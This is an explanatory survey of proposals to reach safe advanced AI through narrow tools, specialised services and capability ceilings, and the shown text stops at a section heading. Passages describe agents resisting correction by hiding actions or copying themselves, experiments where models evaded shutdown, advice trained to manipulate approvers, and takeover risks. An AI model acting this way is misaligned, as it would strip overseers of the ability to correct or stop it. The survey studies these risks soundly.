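# Narrow AI systems as a path to safe advanced AI

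## What is the proposal, and what do its terms mean?

Narrow AI systems are competent in only one or a few domains, such as protein structure, weather or chess. Some researchers, campaigners and companies argue that such systems, or broader ones that stop at about human level, could provide most of the benefits people hope for from far more powerful AI, without the danger of people losing control of it.

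Disease research illustrates the difference between a narrow system and a general agent. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its folded shape. A biologist picks the protein, reads the prediction and decides what to do next. The program does nothing between queries. A general agent told to cure the same disease would have to choose the steps itself. It might work for weeks with occasional human checks, reading the literature, choosing a target, writing software, commissioning experiments, spending money and delegating tasks to copies of itself. Agents already do some of this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, lists among recent feats groups of agents that pit hypotheses against one another to find new uses for existing drugs. Either approach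 might lead to a treatment, but only the agent follows a plan that someone may later need to interrupt.

### Destination or stepping stone

The proposal has two forms. In one, AI development should stop at specialised and limited systems, at least for a long time. The best-known advocates of this form are Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, and Max Tegmark, who researches AI at MIT. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people all at once, chiefly by capping computing power, and that developers should build "Tool AI" instead. Tool AI stays under human direction because it lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability. In medicine, that would mean building better instruments for biologists and chemists instead of an artificial scientist.

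The other form treats limited systems as a way to reach powerful ones safely. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, imagines a "limited AI" that does research on how to achieve safety without the limitations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would not pursue goals in the world. The paper offers it as a building block for further advances, an assistant in safety research, and a guardrail against agents that other people build anyway. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes the process as two feedback loops, one in which access to more capable AI speeds up work on capabilities, and another in which safe access to it can speed up work on safety. The plan succeeds if the safety loop keeps pace with the capabilities loop.

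The two forms overlap. Aguirre is open to more powerful systems once people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely, and hopes that AI-powered proof software will help provide that understanding. Tegmark likewise wants superintelligence prohibited until its safety is scientifically assured and the public accepts it. The camps differ mainly in how much they expect the limited systems to help make the stronger ones safe.

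### The basic terms

A narrow system needs retraining before it can take on a new kind of task. This might matter for safety because, as Aguirre points out, the system's scope is predictable even when its results are not. A chess program can play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. A general system is competent across most intellectual domains, and people can turn it to new tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. Its capabilities and methods are uncertain, as well as its results.

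The difference between narrow and general AI is a matter of degree. Aguirre gives AlphaFold as an example of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, counts AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt models of protein structure to predict how proteins interact or where small molecules bind. Both programs are much narrower than a chatbot, but a rule that permits "narrow" systems would have to define how wide a range of tasks they may perform.

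An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. A passive system supplies information and leaves any action to its user. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts on its own, with passive systems at the low end and agents at the high end.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Authors set quite different thresholds for these terms. For Genewein and colleagues, AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence should beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Aguirre's "full" AGI works at or above the level of top experts in roughly everything. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first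 AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as today's models already are. Anyone who wants to limit general systems to "human level" therefore needs to specify which humans and which tasks.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect the AI systems that shape what happens to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. People could also gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it. Narrowness is a much more obvious defence against active loss of control than against these other kinds.

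### Autonomy, generality and capability

Aguirre's central device is a diagram of three overlapping circles, which stand for autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how competent it is at those tasks). The danger zone is where all three are high. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed levels of performance, generality and autonomy as a way to measure progress and assess risk. Aguirre adds the idea of treating the overlap as something to avoid. Tegmark uses the same scheme. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a summary of a 2025 talk in Lisbon, Tegmark called the three properties "superpowers" and argued that tools with one or two of them stay controllable.

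Four systems show how the scheme works.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High, in protein structure |
| A self-driving car better than any human driver | High | Low | High, in driving |
| A strong question-answering model | Low | High | High in many domains |
| A frontier agent of late 2026 | High and rising | High | High in many domains, uneven |

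The ratings of AlphaFold and the car come from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors and Tegmark on its steering committee. It reproduces Aguirre's diagram and judges that such a car would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, however well and independently it drove, because it could do nothing but drive. The question-answering model is what Aguirre calls a passive "oracle", which the scheme permits. For the frontier agent, Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and have found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. People still set such tasks, so the agent is not fully autonomous, but it is the only system in the table with a high rating in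 every column.

A system outside the overlap is not necessarily safe. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, warns that systems with two of the properties will need major efforts to manage. It compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can cause serious injury but does not seek anyone out, and AGI to a pet tiger.

The scheme has two weaknesses. First, "high" has no unit of measurement, and Aguirre describes the categories as points on continuous spectra, so where the danger zone begins is a matter of judgement. Second, autonomy depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself. Aguirre notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in other software. A system in the third row of the table can therefore move to the fourth without new training, which makes low autonomy a less secure protection than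 low generality.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* pairs each of the diagram's three properties with a line of research: confining an agent so that it can affect little, removing whole areas of knowledge from a model, and using a model no more intelligent than its task requires. It adds that such methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

### Why a capable agent might resist correction

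The proposal responds to the worry that an agent with the wrong goal could have a reason to resist correction. Suppose developers want an agent to reduce deaths from a disease, but training gives it the goal of keeping recorded deaths low. If its operators notice a problem and decide to retrain it or switch it off, it will no longer work to lower that number. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to prevent the correction by hiding what it is doing, persuading the operators to wait, or running a copy of itself elsewhere. It needs no fear of death or ill will to do so. The same reasoning holds for many other goals, because an agent that is switched off achieves few of them. Theorists call this tendency instrumental convergence. A more capable agent is more likely to recognize that reason and to succeed in preventing the correction. The reasoning does not apply to AlphaFold, which has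 no plan that a shutdown would interrupt.

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when no one has been careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that was fully consistent with its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

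*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) breaks the argument into steps and finds premises missing. Survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. For example, the agent may also care about human preferences, and that concern could outweigh the rest. Even if agents would avoid shutdown in many situations, they might not avoid it where continuing to operate leads to catastrophe, which many goals would count as a terrible result. The argument therefore supports the claim that a badly trained agent could resist correction. Showing that it "probably will, with disastrous effects" requires further assumptions about what training puts into agents.

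Experiments so far suggest that AI models do sometimes resist being shut down, but that this varies between models and depends on the circumstances. Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models avoided an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs so that they could keep solving maths problems. The resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told models exactly how to comply, so confusion may explain much of it. To address this, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, gave models a way to verify that a stop request was genuine. Four leading closed models then failed to stop in about 1% of cases or fewer, and one open model in up to 11.7%. Some models verified the request and still carried on, citing unfinished work, even though they had little to gain by continuing.

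The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would all have to hold for a severe loss of control: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Most safety research on general systems tries to reduce the propensity by giving them the right goals. The case for narrow systems is that it may be easier to withhold the capabilities and the opportunity, so that a system with the wrong goal can do only limited damage.

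### What has to be true

The proposal rests on six claims, and one can accept some of them and doubt others.

1. The benefits can be had this way. *Engineering the future* promises "(almost) everything humanity wants", and concedes that cures would take longer to arrive.
2. Developers can build such systems. A strong specialist has to be possible without a strong general system behind it, and broad knowledge may turn out to be part of what makes a specialist good.
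3. People can have good grounds to trust each system. Aguirre wants a guarantee wherever a system acts by itself, meaning a stated probability that it stays within set limits and a reason to believe the number.
4. Trust can be extended. In a chain of trust, people use each trusted system to check the next, more capable one, and the check has to work even though the checker is the weaker of the two.
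5. The whole stays controllable. Aguirre would join several models and ordinary programs into composite systems in which no single part comes close to AGI. The composite would be highly general and highly capable, which is two of the three dangerous properties, so everything depends on people keeping hold of the third.
6. Others hold to the limits. A capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may be, protects nobody if a rival developer or state ignores it.

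The two forms of the proposal depend on different claims. If tools are the end goal, their benefits must be large enough to satisfy people for a long time, and the limits must last as long as superintelligence would be dangerous. If tools are steps toward later systems, modest early benefits are enough, because the later systems would bring the rest, and the limits need to last only until those systems are ready. But trust in each system would then have to support trust in the next, without a serious mistake at any stage.

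The claims also differ in how much harm would follow if they were wrong. Aguirre argues that waiting has an enormous advantage over rushing, because almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards of AGI if it came later and safely, whereas a loss of control might be irreversible. The exceptions include people now dying of diseases that a faster route might have cured, and people disagree about how much weight they should get.

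The claim about limits conflicts most directly with the current direction of AI development. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, general systems mostly assisted users and left them to act, though companies were already shifting towards agents. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* finds that frontier systems have since become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising in early 2026. The strongest systems of late 2026 are general and increasingly act on their own. Developers could once have kept to tools by not building such systems, but they would now have to move away from products that companies already sell and many people use.

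## How could many specialised services do the work of one general intelligence?

A group of specialists can have abilities that none of its members has. An aircraft maker can design an airliner, though none of its employees could do so alone. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, applied this idea to AI in two reports for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. If Drexler is right, people could get general ability from limited systems and would have much less reason to build a general agent.

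### Learners that start almost empty

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) supposes that AI systems have become able to improve AI rapidly, nobody understands what is inside them, companies will use them anyway, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. He asks what people could still do with such systems at low risk.

Drexler proposes using AI systems' skill at improving AI to make a system smaller. A developer would ask one AI system to rewrite another as the shortest program that can still learn a range of tasks when taught, rather than asking for higher scores on those tasks, as developers normally would. The shortest program is the one with the minimum description length (MDL), which is roughly the number of bits it takes to specify a system. Facts about the world take up many bits and are easy to supply later, so this process would tend to drop them. The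 resulting learner could learn any language, as an infant can, but would have no vocabulary, because general reasoning can't tell it whether its teachers speak Chinese or English. The process would probably also drop any plan for acting in the world, since a specific plan has to contain specific facts.

The low-risk path then goes roughly like this:

1. Developers improve AI in measured, repeatable steps and save copies along the way, so that they can return to an earlier, harmless version.
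2. They distil a learner with minimal content.
3. They teach copies of it separate specialties and control what each copy sees. A designer of hypersonic aircraft would study structures, heat and airflow, but not politics.
4. They give each specialist a problem and a fixed amount of computing power, and it delivers an answer.
5. They restart it from the same saved state for the next problem, so that it carries nothing over.

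This design was theoretical. Drexler acknowledged that in some fields it would be very hard to judge how much a specialist could infer from what it had learned, and that individually safe specialists could combine into a risky system.

### Learning and competence

The 2015 plan relies on a distinction between the ability to learn and the ability to perform. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines a drug that stops a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories. The scientist can still solve hard problems, so competence doesn't require continued learning, even in humans.

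AI developers routinely separate learning from performing tasks. Training produces a model, and each released version can be a fixed piece of software. The developer can train a new version on experience gathered by many copies, then send the update to all of them. For example, a self-driving car can improve through an update based on other cars' accidents, without having to learn from its own.

A superhuman learner may know almost nothing, and a superhuman performer may be unable to learn anything new. This separation matters for control because testers can examine a fixed system before release and know that the same system will be running afterwards, which they can't do with a system that keeps changing itself. However, an agent whose software never changes can still pursue a goal through a task that lasts for weeks.

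### From separate services to general ability

The 2019 report describes how Drexler expected AI to develop even without an emergency. Its basic unit is the AI service, a system that delivers a bounded result for a given task with bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is the standard example. Knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology can improve a translation, but the task ends when the translation is delivered. A system can therefore have broad knowledge without having broad goals.

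Services can call on one another. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents safety proposals as diagrams of decisions and objectives. In its diagram of specialised services, each service has its own decision and objective, and links show where the output of one service becomes the input of another.

No fixed list of services could cover every task, because people keep thinking of new tasks. Drexler therefore includes services that develop other services. He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers one region. The system represents a request as a list of numbers and looks for the service whose numbers are closest. (Alibaba was already matching customers to products this way, among billions of items.) If no service covers the request, a slower and more expensive service trains a new system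 to handle it. If that is not enough, research services look for a better architecture, training method or set of data. Drexler calls this arrangement "comprehensive AI services". It is general because it can keep extending itself, although no single system in it has to be general.

A collection of specialised services can supply agents among its products, such as a stable agent that drives a car. But Drexler rejects the idea that progress requires a general agent that rewrites itself. He argues that such an agent would offer "no compelling value", since services could do whatever people wanted from it.

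He applies the same reasoning to AI research. As AI advances, people will be able to automate more human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and that will bring further advances. The work divides into loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, none of which requires a system that is competent at everything. AI technology as a whole could then improve recursively, with each round speeding up the next, without any self-improving agent.

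Drexler thought that this could become very fast, which is a danger in itself, but that people could supervise it without slowing it down. They could set the direction of basic research and monitor its products without taking part in each step. Applications that affect the world directly would need much closer human involvement.

### An example: a city's power grid

Drexler's 2015 report works out an architecture for engineering design, which the 2019 report develops further. Suppose a city wants to rebuild its power grid to cope with electric cars and hotter summers. Applied to that project, the architecture might look like this:

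| Service | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The planners' wishes, sketches and answers | Annotated diagrams and tables of requirements |
| Specification | Diagrams and tables of requirements | A formal description of demand, equipment limits, cost and reliability, with any conflicts flagged |
| Design generation | The formal description and useful past designs | Candidate layouts of lines, substations and batteries |
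| Simulation | A candidate layout | Predicted power flows, losses and failures, for example in a heatwave |
| Evaluation | Candidate layouts and simulation results | Scores, which guide the next round of designs |
| Catalogue | Designs that are new and perform well | Indexed designs that later projects can reuse |
| Explanation | The best candidates and their scores | A few options in plain language, with costs, benefits and risks |

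The planners choose the goals, such as how many hours of blackout per year the city will tolerate and how much it will spend. If the specification service finds that the budget is too small for that level of reliability, it sends the question back to them. Design, simulation and evaluation can then run through thousands of rounds without anyone watching. The council picks an option, and engineers and regulators check it before anyone orders cable. No service in the table decides that the city needs a new grid. The engineering services also don't need to know about the council's politics, because a separate service handles the conversation.

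Drexler sees human oversight as part of design work rather than something that slows it down, because much of design is finding out what the client wants. He says the same of biomedical research, where law and institutional rules already require people to oversee experiments and treatments. Asking a single agent to "cure cancer" raises the problem of specifying everything it must not do along the way. Drexler would instead divide the work among services that propose experiments, model biological systems, compare proposals and describe their likely consequences for patients, and leave approvals to people.

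Approval is only useful if the advice is honest. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points to the city, and the council would accept an honest description of it half the time. If developers train the advisory service to maximise the benefit the city actually receives, honest advice earns 5 points on average. A misleading description that wins approval nine times out of ten earns 9, so training favours manipulation. Drexler proposes scoring the advice by what the plan would be worth if the council accepted it. Both descriptions then earn 10, so misleading the council gains nothing. He concedes that competition could undo this, because developers may win more customers with advice that people like to hear.

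### Would an integrated system do better?

The early debate was mostly about performance. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that a superintelligence composed of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single agent with unbounded goals. He also expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services were hard to make safe individually, while weak ones were hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

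Ngo's main argument was that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his critique of Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, draw on wide background knowledge and revise the impression as he went. It is hard to see how an "understanding" service would pass that to an "essay-writing" service. Ngo accepted that an intelligent system might have parts, but he questioned whether people could specify the parts and the connections between them, when systems that learned their own internal structure were already outperforming hand-designed ones. He also pointed out that humans use mostly the same faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it takes less work to build them once, in one system, and less still if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining.

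Drexler bases the opposing case on specialisation. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another day to day, so merging them would gain little. Putting them all in one black box would reproduce the same division of labour but hide it. He cites a translation system in which one component passed sentence fragments to a few "experts" out of a pool of thousands. The experts started out alike and specialised during training. This shows that specialisation helps, but it also supports Ngo, because the system learned its division of labour as a whole and no engineer assigned each expert a known task.

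Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report in a post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, likewise thought that unified agents seemed to work better. But Shah thought services might come first, because existing methods trained systems to do well over limited periods and it was unclear how to get very long-term planning out of them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why someone wouldn't connect a planning service to a service that carries out plans as soon as both existed. Shah agreed that this was a key question, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

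Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) was more sympathetic. Alexander wrote that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers could build a separate car, crane and gun. But he had three doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense from many fields. Agents might be easier to train than services. And thinking well may itself involve agency, since a good thinker chooses what to read and whom to ask. Alexander also expected pressure to build agents because they would be more effective. Some early readers pointed to an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen on why tools tend to become agents.

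Drexler expected AI research to become almost fully automated, but he thought this didn't require a single agent that does it all. Alexander's review gets this part of the model wrong. He says that human researchers would still have to put the services' insights together, and that automating all of AI research would be nobody's first choice.

### What large language models changed

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the 2019 report. In 2023, after GPT-4, Drexler reviewed the report and concluded that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was nothing like he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler took this to show that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can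 adapt a general model to a narrow role with some extra training or just with instructions.

He also conceded that language models weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complex to build than a set of services, though he did not think they had refuted it, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. As in 2019, he thought people would probably build such agents, although he saw no good argument that they would be more valuable than services. It worried him that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could also act out the worst kinds of agent. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, eventually working much like general agents while remaining easier to monitor and correct.

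By late 2026, Drexler's predictions about the form AI would take have mostly failed. In 2019 he wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. Single general models now supply most AI services. He thought it would be surprising if one network architecture were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. Nobody has shown that one is best for everything, but a single family of designs, the transformer, now handles text, images and code. He also found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for a generic system. That hasn't fully happened, but general agents already do some of this work.

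The forecast about demand has also held up poorly. It holds only if read narrowly, because the agent that Drexler thought would offer no compelling value was an opaque system that modifies itself, and the agents that companies sell today are mostly fixed between releases. But he also thought that economic and military competition did not in themselves call for general, self-directed agents, and companies now compete to sell agents that carry out long and varied tasks with little supervision. Ngo was more accurate, since the abilities that many services share did end up in one system, which can take on new tasks from a few lines of instruction.

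Drexler's account of how AI improves has held up much better. Developers still train a model, test it and release it as a product, and AI speeds up that process by producing training data, grading answers and writing code. This has not required any single system to rewrite itself. The distinction between learning and competence also remains useful, although it is less clear than it was in 2019. A model with fixed software can learn a good deal within a single task from the documents and results it sees, and it can save notes for the next task. Developers can still wipe those notes and start again from a known state, as the 2015 report recommended, but doing so makes the model somewhat less useful.

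The safety case is the hardest part of Drexler's account to carry over to general models. In his account, different systems propose, criticise and test, and their checks are useful because the systems are independent. A developer in late 2026 can fill every row of the power-grid table with copies of one general model under different instructions. The division of labour would look the same, but a blind spot in the model that draws up the design could also be a blind spot in the model that evaluates it. Drexler replied in 2023 that developers can make models differ through training and instructions, and can choose whether they share memory or communicate at all. Developers have to take these precautions deliberately, whereas separately built specialists would have had much of that independence anyway.

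## How would the plans that stop short of superintelligence work?

Drexler expected people to build general agents even though he saw little need for them. Four later plans try to prevent or delay the most dangerous of these agents. *A Narrow Path* (2024) comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published that November, Suleyman (2025) described what his division, Microsoft AI, wanted to build instead of an all-purpose superintelligence. Plan A, written by staff at the AI Futures Project, appeared in July 2026. The nonprofit had earlier published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of an AI race that ends badly.

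| Plan | What it allows | What it forbids | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* | Narrow systems, passive oracles, general systems at human level, and composites that people control | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability | A way to build AGI with a guarantee that it is safe and beneficial |
| *A Narrow Path* | AI that people can control | Superintelligence, for at least 20 years, and other AI that people cannot control | No set date; the last phase develops the science for powerful AI under human control |
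| Humanist superintelligence | Systems far above human level in particular domains, with limited autonomy | Unbounded, highly autonomous systems, but only at Microsoft | No stated condition |
| Plan A | Ever stronger general systems, up to the level of top human experts | Anything above a capability ceiling that the US and China raise together | High confidence that the systems' goals match people's, which the scenario dates to 2040 |

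Microsoft can follow its own plan without anyone's permission. The other three would need governments to impose limits on every developer.

### Tools while the science matures

Aguirre would permit many kinds of system, but with extra rules for some. In Keep The Future Human, he calls for strong restrictions on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify, because users can remove the safeguards. He also wants laws against AI that impersonates people, and numerical guarantees for systems that act by themselves. Even with these rules, he says only that tools are "probably manageable", and only while they stay comparable to the best systems of early 2025. Developers have since gone well past that level. A government that adopted the plan today would have to make companies return to weaker systems or accept stronger tools than those Aguirre considered probably manageable.

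Alongside bans, Aguirre suggests that governments build an "Apollo project" for trustworthy systems instead of a "Manhattan project" to reach AGI first. It would develop chips with built-in security, so that governments can manage large amounts of computing power, and mathematical methods for proving that a feature such as an off-switch is present. It would also rewrite existing software in a verifiably secure form and invest in AI for science. The work on proofs matters most for the plan's final stage, for which Aguirre sets no date.

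*A Narrow Path* divides the work into three phases:

- **Safety.** Countries immediately create institutions and laws that stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. These measures should hold off superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Stability.** International institutions keep the controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue project.
- **Flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure intelligence and predict what AI systems can do, and engineers learn to make AI that is safe by design.

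The first set of measures should last 20 years, and the ban would not lapse automatically at the end. The order of the phases reflects a worry that research on powerful AI is unsafe while developers are racing. The plan still ends with powerful AI, in the hope that it will help end disease and extreme poverty. Its weak point, like that of Aguirre's plan, is that it depends on a science that doesn't exist yet, and nobody knows whether 20 years would be enough to create it.

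In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose stopping sooner. Their treaty would halt dangerous advances in capability until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe, but would let people keep using current, safe AI applications. People would therefore have roughly the AI that exists when the treaty is signed, including general systems, while Aguirre and ControlAI leave more room for new kinds of tool.

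### Microsoft's specialised superintelligence

Suleyman thinks a superintelligence that kept improving itself would need constant containment (limits on what it can do) and constant alignment (work to make its goals and behaviour match what people want). He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met can explain how to guarantee either. He therefore wants systems that address particular problems and have real restrictions on their autonomy. He argues that a series of these would be easier to contain and align than one unlimited system, and would deliver almost all the benefits.

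His most developed example is medical diagnosis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult cases as a challenge to its readers. Microsoft tested a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO on these cases, and it got 85% right. Suleyman puts the best human doctors at about 20% and says they needed many more expensive tests. The doctors in Microsoft's study worked without colleagues or textbooks, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary hospital, but the result is still strong for a system with a single job.

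But only MAI-DxO's job is narrow. Suleyman calls it an "orchestrator", and it directs general language models that can also write code or essays. Even if a hospital used it only as a specialist, whoever ran the underlying models would still have a general system. This fits Drexler's later view that general models make specialisation easier, but it weakens the claim that a specialised product is safer because it is specialised. Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion for everyone, would hardly even have a narrow job. It would have to be competent in most domains to help people learn, get things done and cope with daily life.

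Microsoft's wider ambitions also go beyond narrow AI. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, Suleyman expected his team to produce frontier models within a year or two. He also said the company was pursuing, and should pursue, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. "We are accelerationists," he told Axios, though he added that progress needs some constraints.

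In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027. Rules like these make sense for general agents but would be pointless for AlphaFold. Microsoft relies less than Aguirre would on limiting what its systems can do, and more on training capable systems to behave well.

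### Plan A's timetable

Plan A aims to delay superintelligence. It rests on the belief that people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the US government makes good decisions and everyone else behaves as they normally would. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* stresses that the story is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

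Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the main dates in the scenario:

- **2029.** The US proposes a deal and China accepts. Developers stop training new models but keep running existing ones, and most other countries join.
- **2030.** Training resumes under shared rules, with almost all AI research open to view.
- **2030 to 2035.** Companies train stronger and stronger general systems, up to the level of top human experts.
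- **2035.** AI equals or surpasses top experts in every field, and the increase in capability pauses.
- **2038 and 2039.** Alignment becomes a mature science, and people begin to trust some AI systems.
- **2040.** Regulators loosen the limits, institutions hand more and more over to AI, and careful progress towards superintelligence resumes.

The US and China would raise the capability ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train the models and sell access to them. The resulting systems would be available to everyone in the world. Neither country could then gain much by going faster, as long as each could check what the other was doing.

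Accounts differ on how long the pause would last. Alexander writes of spending about ten years with AI at the level of top human geniuses, but also puts the handover at around 2040, which leaves only about five years. The decade makes more sense as the length of the whole slowdown, from the deal to the handover. The pause can also continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to the summary of the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors.

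During the pause, safety would depend mainly on keeping the AI systems in secure data centres and monitoring them. Researchers would try to make the systems honest and cooperative, even if they could not yet guarantee good behaviour in every situation. They would then set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The hope is that the systems would eventually replace today's poorly understood models with ones that people understand much better, perhaps well enough to prove them safe. Other copies would work on diseases, engineering and most other problems that people want solved.

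Alexander gives several reasons for not staying at this level permanently. International agreements tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Secret projects could slowly catch up, and better chips and algorithms would eventually put dangerous AI within reach of small groups. Delaying the help that AI could give also leaves more time for other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He concludes that the delay should last decades at most. These are mainly arguments that a limit would be hard to keep, so a reader who expects a treaty to last will find them much less persuasive.

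A handover to AI is an unusual ending for a plan about keeping control. In Alexander's account, aligned AI would get the final say over a few decisive matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons, while human governments kept making day-to-day policy. Hamamoto reports that the scenario goes further, with people and institutions giving AI so much to run that humans could no longer shut it all down if they wanted to. This is very close to loss of control, except that people choose it because they have come to trust the systems. Superintelligence would require even stronger evidence than the handover. In the scenario it follows soon afterward, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the story, and that if the AI systems advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

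The authors don't regard any of this as safe in the ordinary sense. Eli Lifland, another of the six, gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% for a race at nearly full speed. Lifland calls the figures rough guesses and is confident only that Plan A is much better than racing. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out the plan. Other safety-critical industries would never accept risks this high, and the authors defend them only by comparing them with the alternatives.

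The timetable may already be too slow. The AI Futures Project announced in the title of a November 2026 update that the intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of progress once AI can do AI research, looked likely in 2027 after all. A deal in 2029 would then come after the explosion it was supposed to prevent. The project had already begun to look for quicker options. *How to pace the US frontier*, which it published in August 2026, suggests that it may be better to start with rules for American companies and extend them to other countries later.

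### Making people smarter first

Another proposal would use the halt to raise human intelligence. Narrow AI tools for biology would help researchers understand and change the genes or brain mechanisms that affect how well people think, and the people who benefited would then work on alignment.

Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large AI training runs. He wrote that he might allow one exception for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on internet text, or train it to the point where it started talking or planning. He would give up even this exception if it complicated the ban.

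Relying on enhanced humans is attractive because it avoids a circular problem. Under Plan A, AI systems would help work out how to make AI systems trustworthy, so people would have to trust those systems to some extent before the problem is solved. Enhanced humans would have human motives. They might still be selfish or mistaken, but people have long experience of dealing with that.

The main drawback is how long this would take. Some supporters hope to enhance adults through gene editing or devices that connect brains to computers, but a co-author of one proposal for editing adults' genes now considers that proposal far too optimistic. Supporters are more hopeful about choosing or changing genes before birth. One of them thinks this could very probably raise intelligence by two standard deviations, or about 30 IQ points, but a child conceived in 2035 would not turn 25 until about 2060. The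 idea therefore needs a halt much longer than Plan A's, and probably longer than the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*. It also raises ethical questions about altering children that a plan for better AI tools does not.

### Is human-level AGI inside the safe zone?

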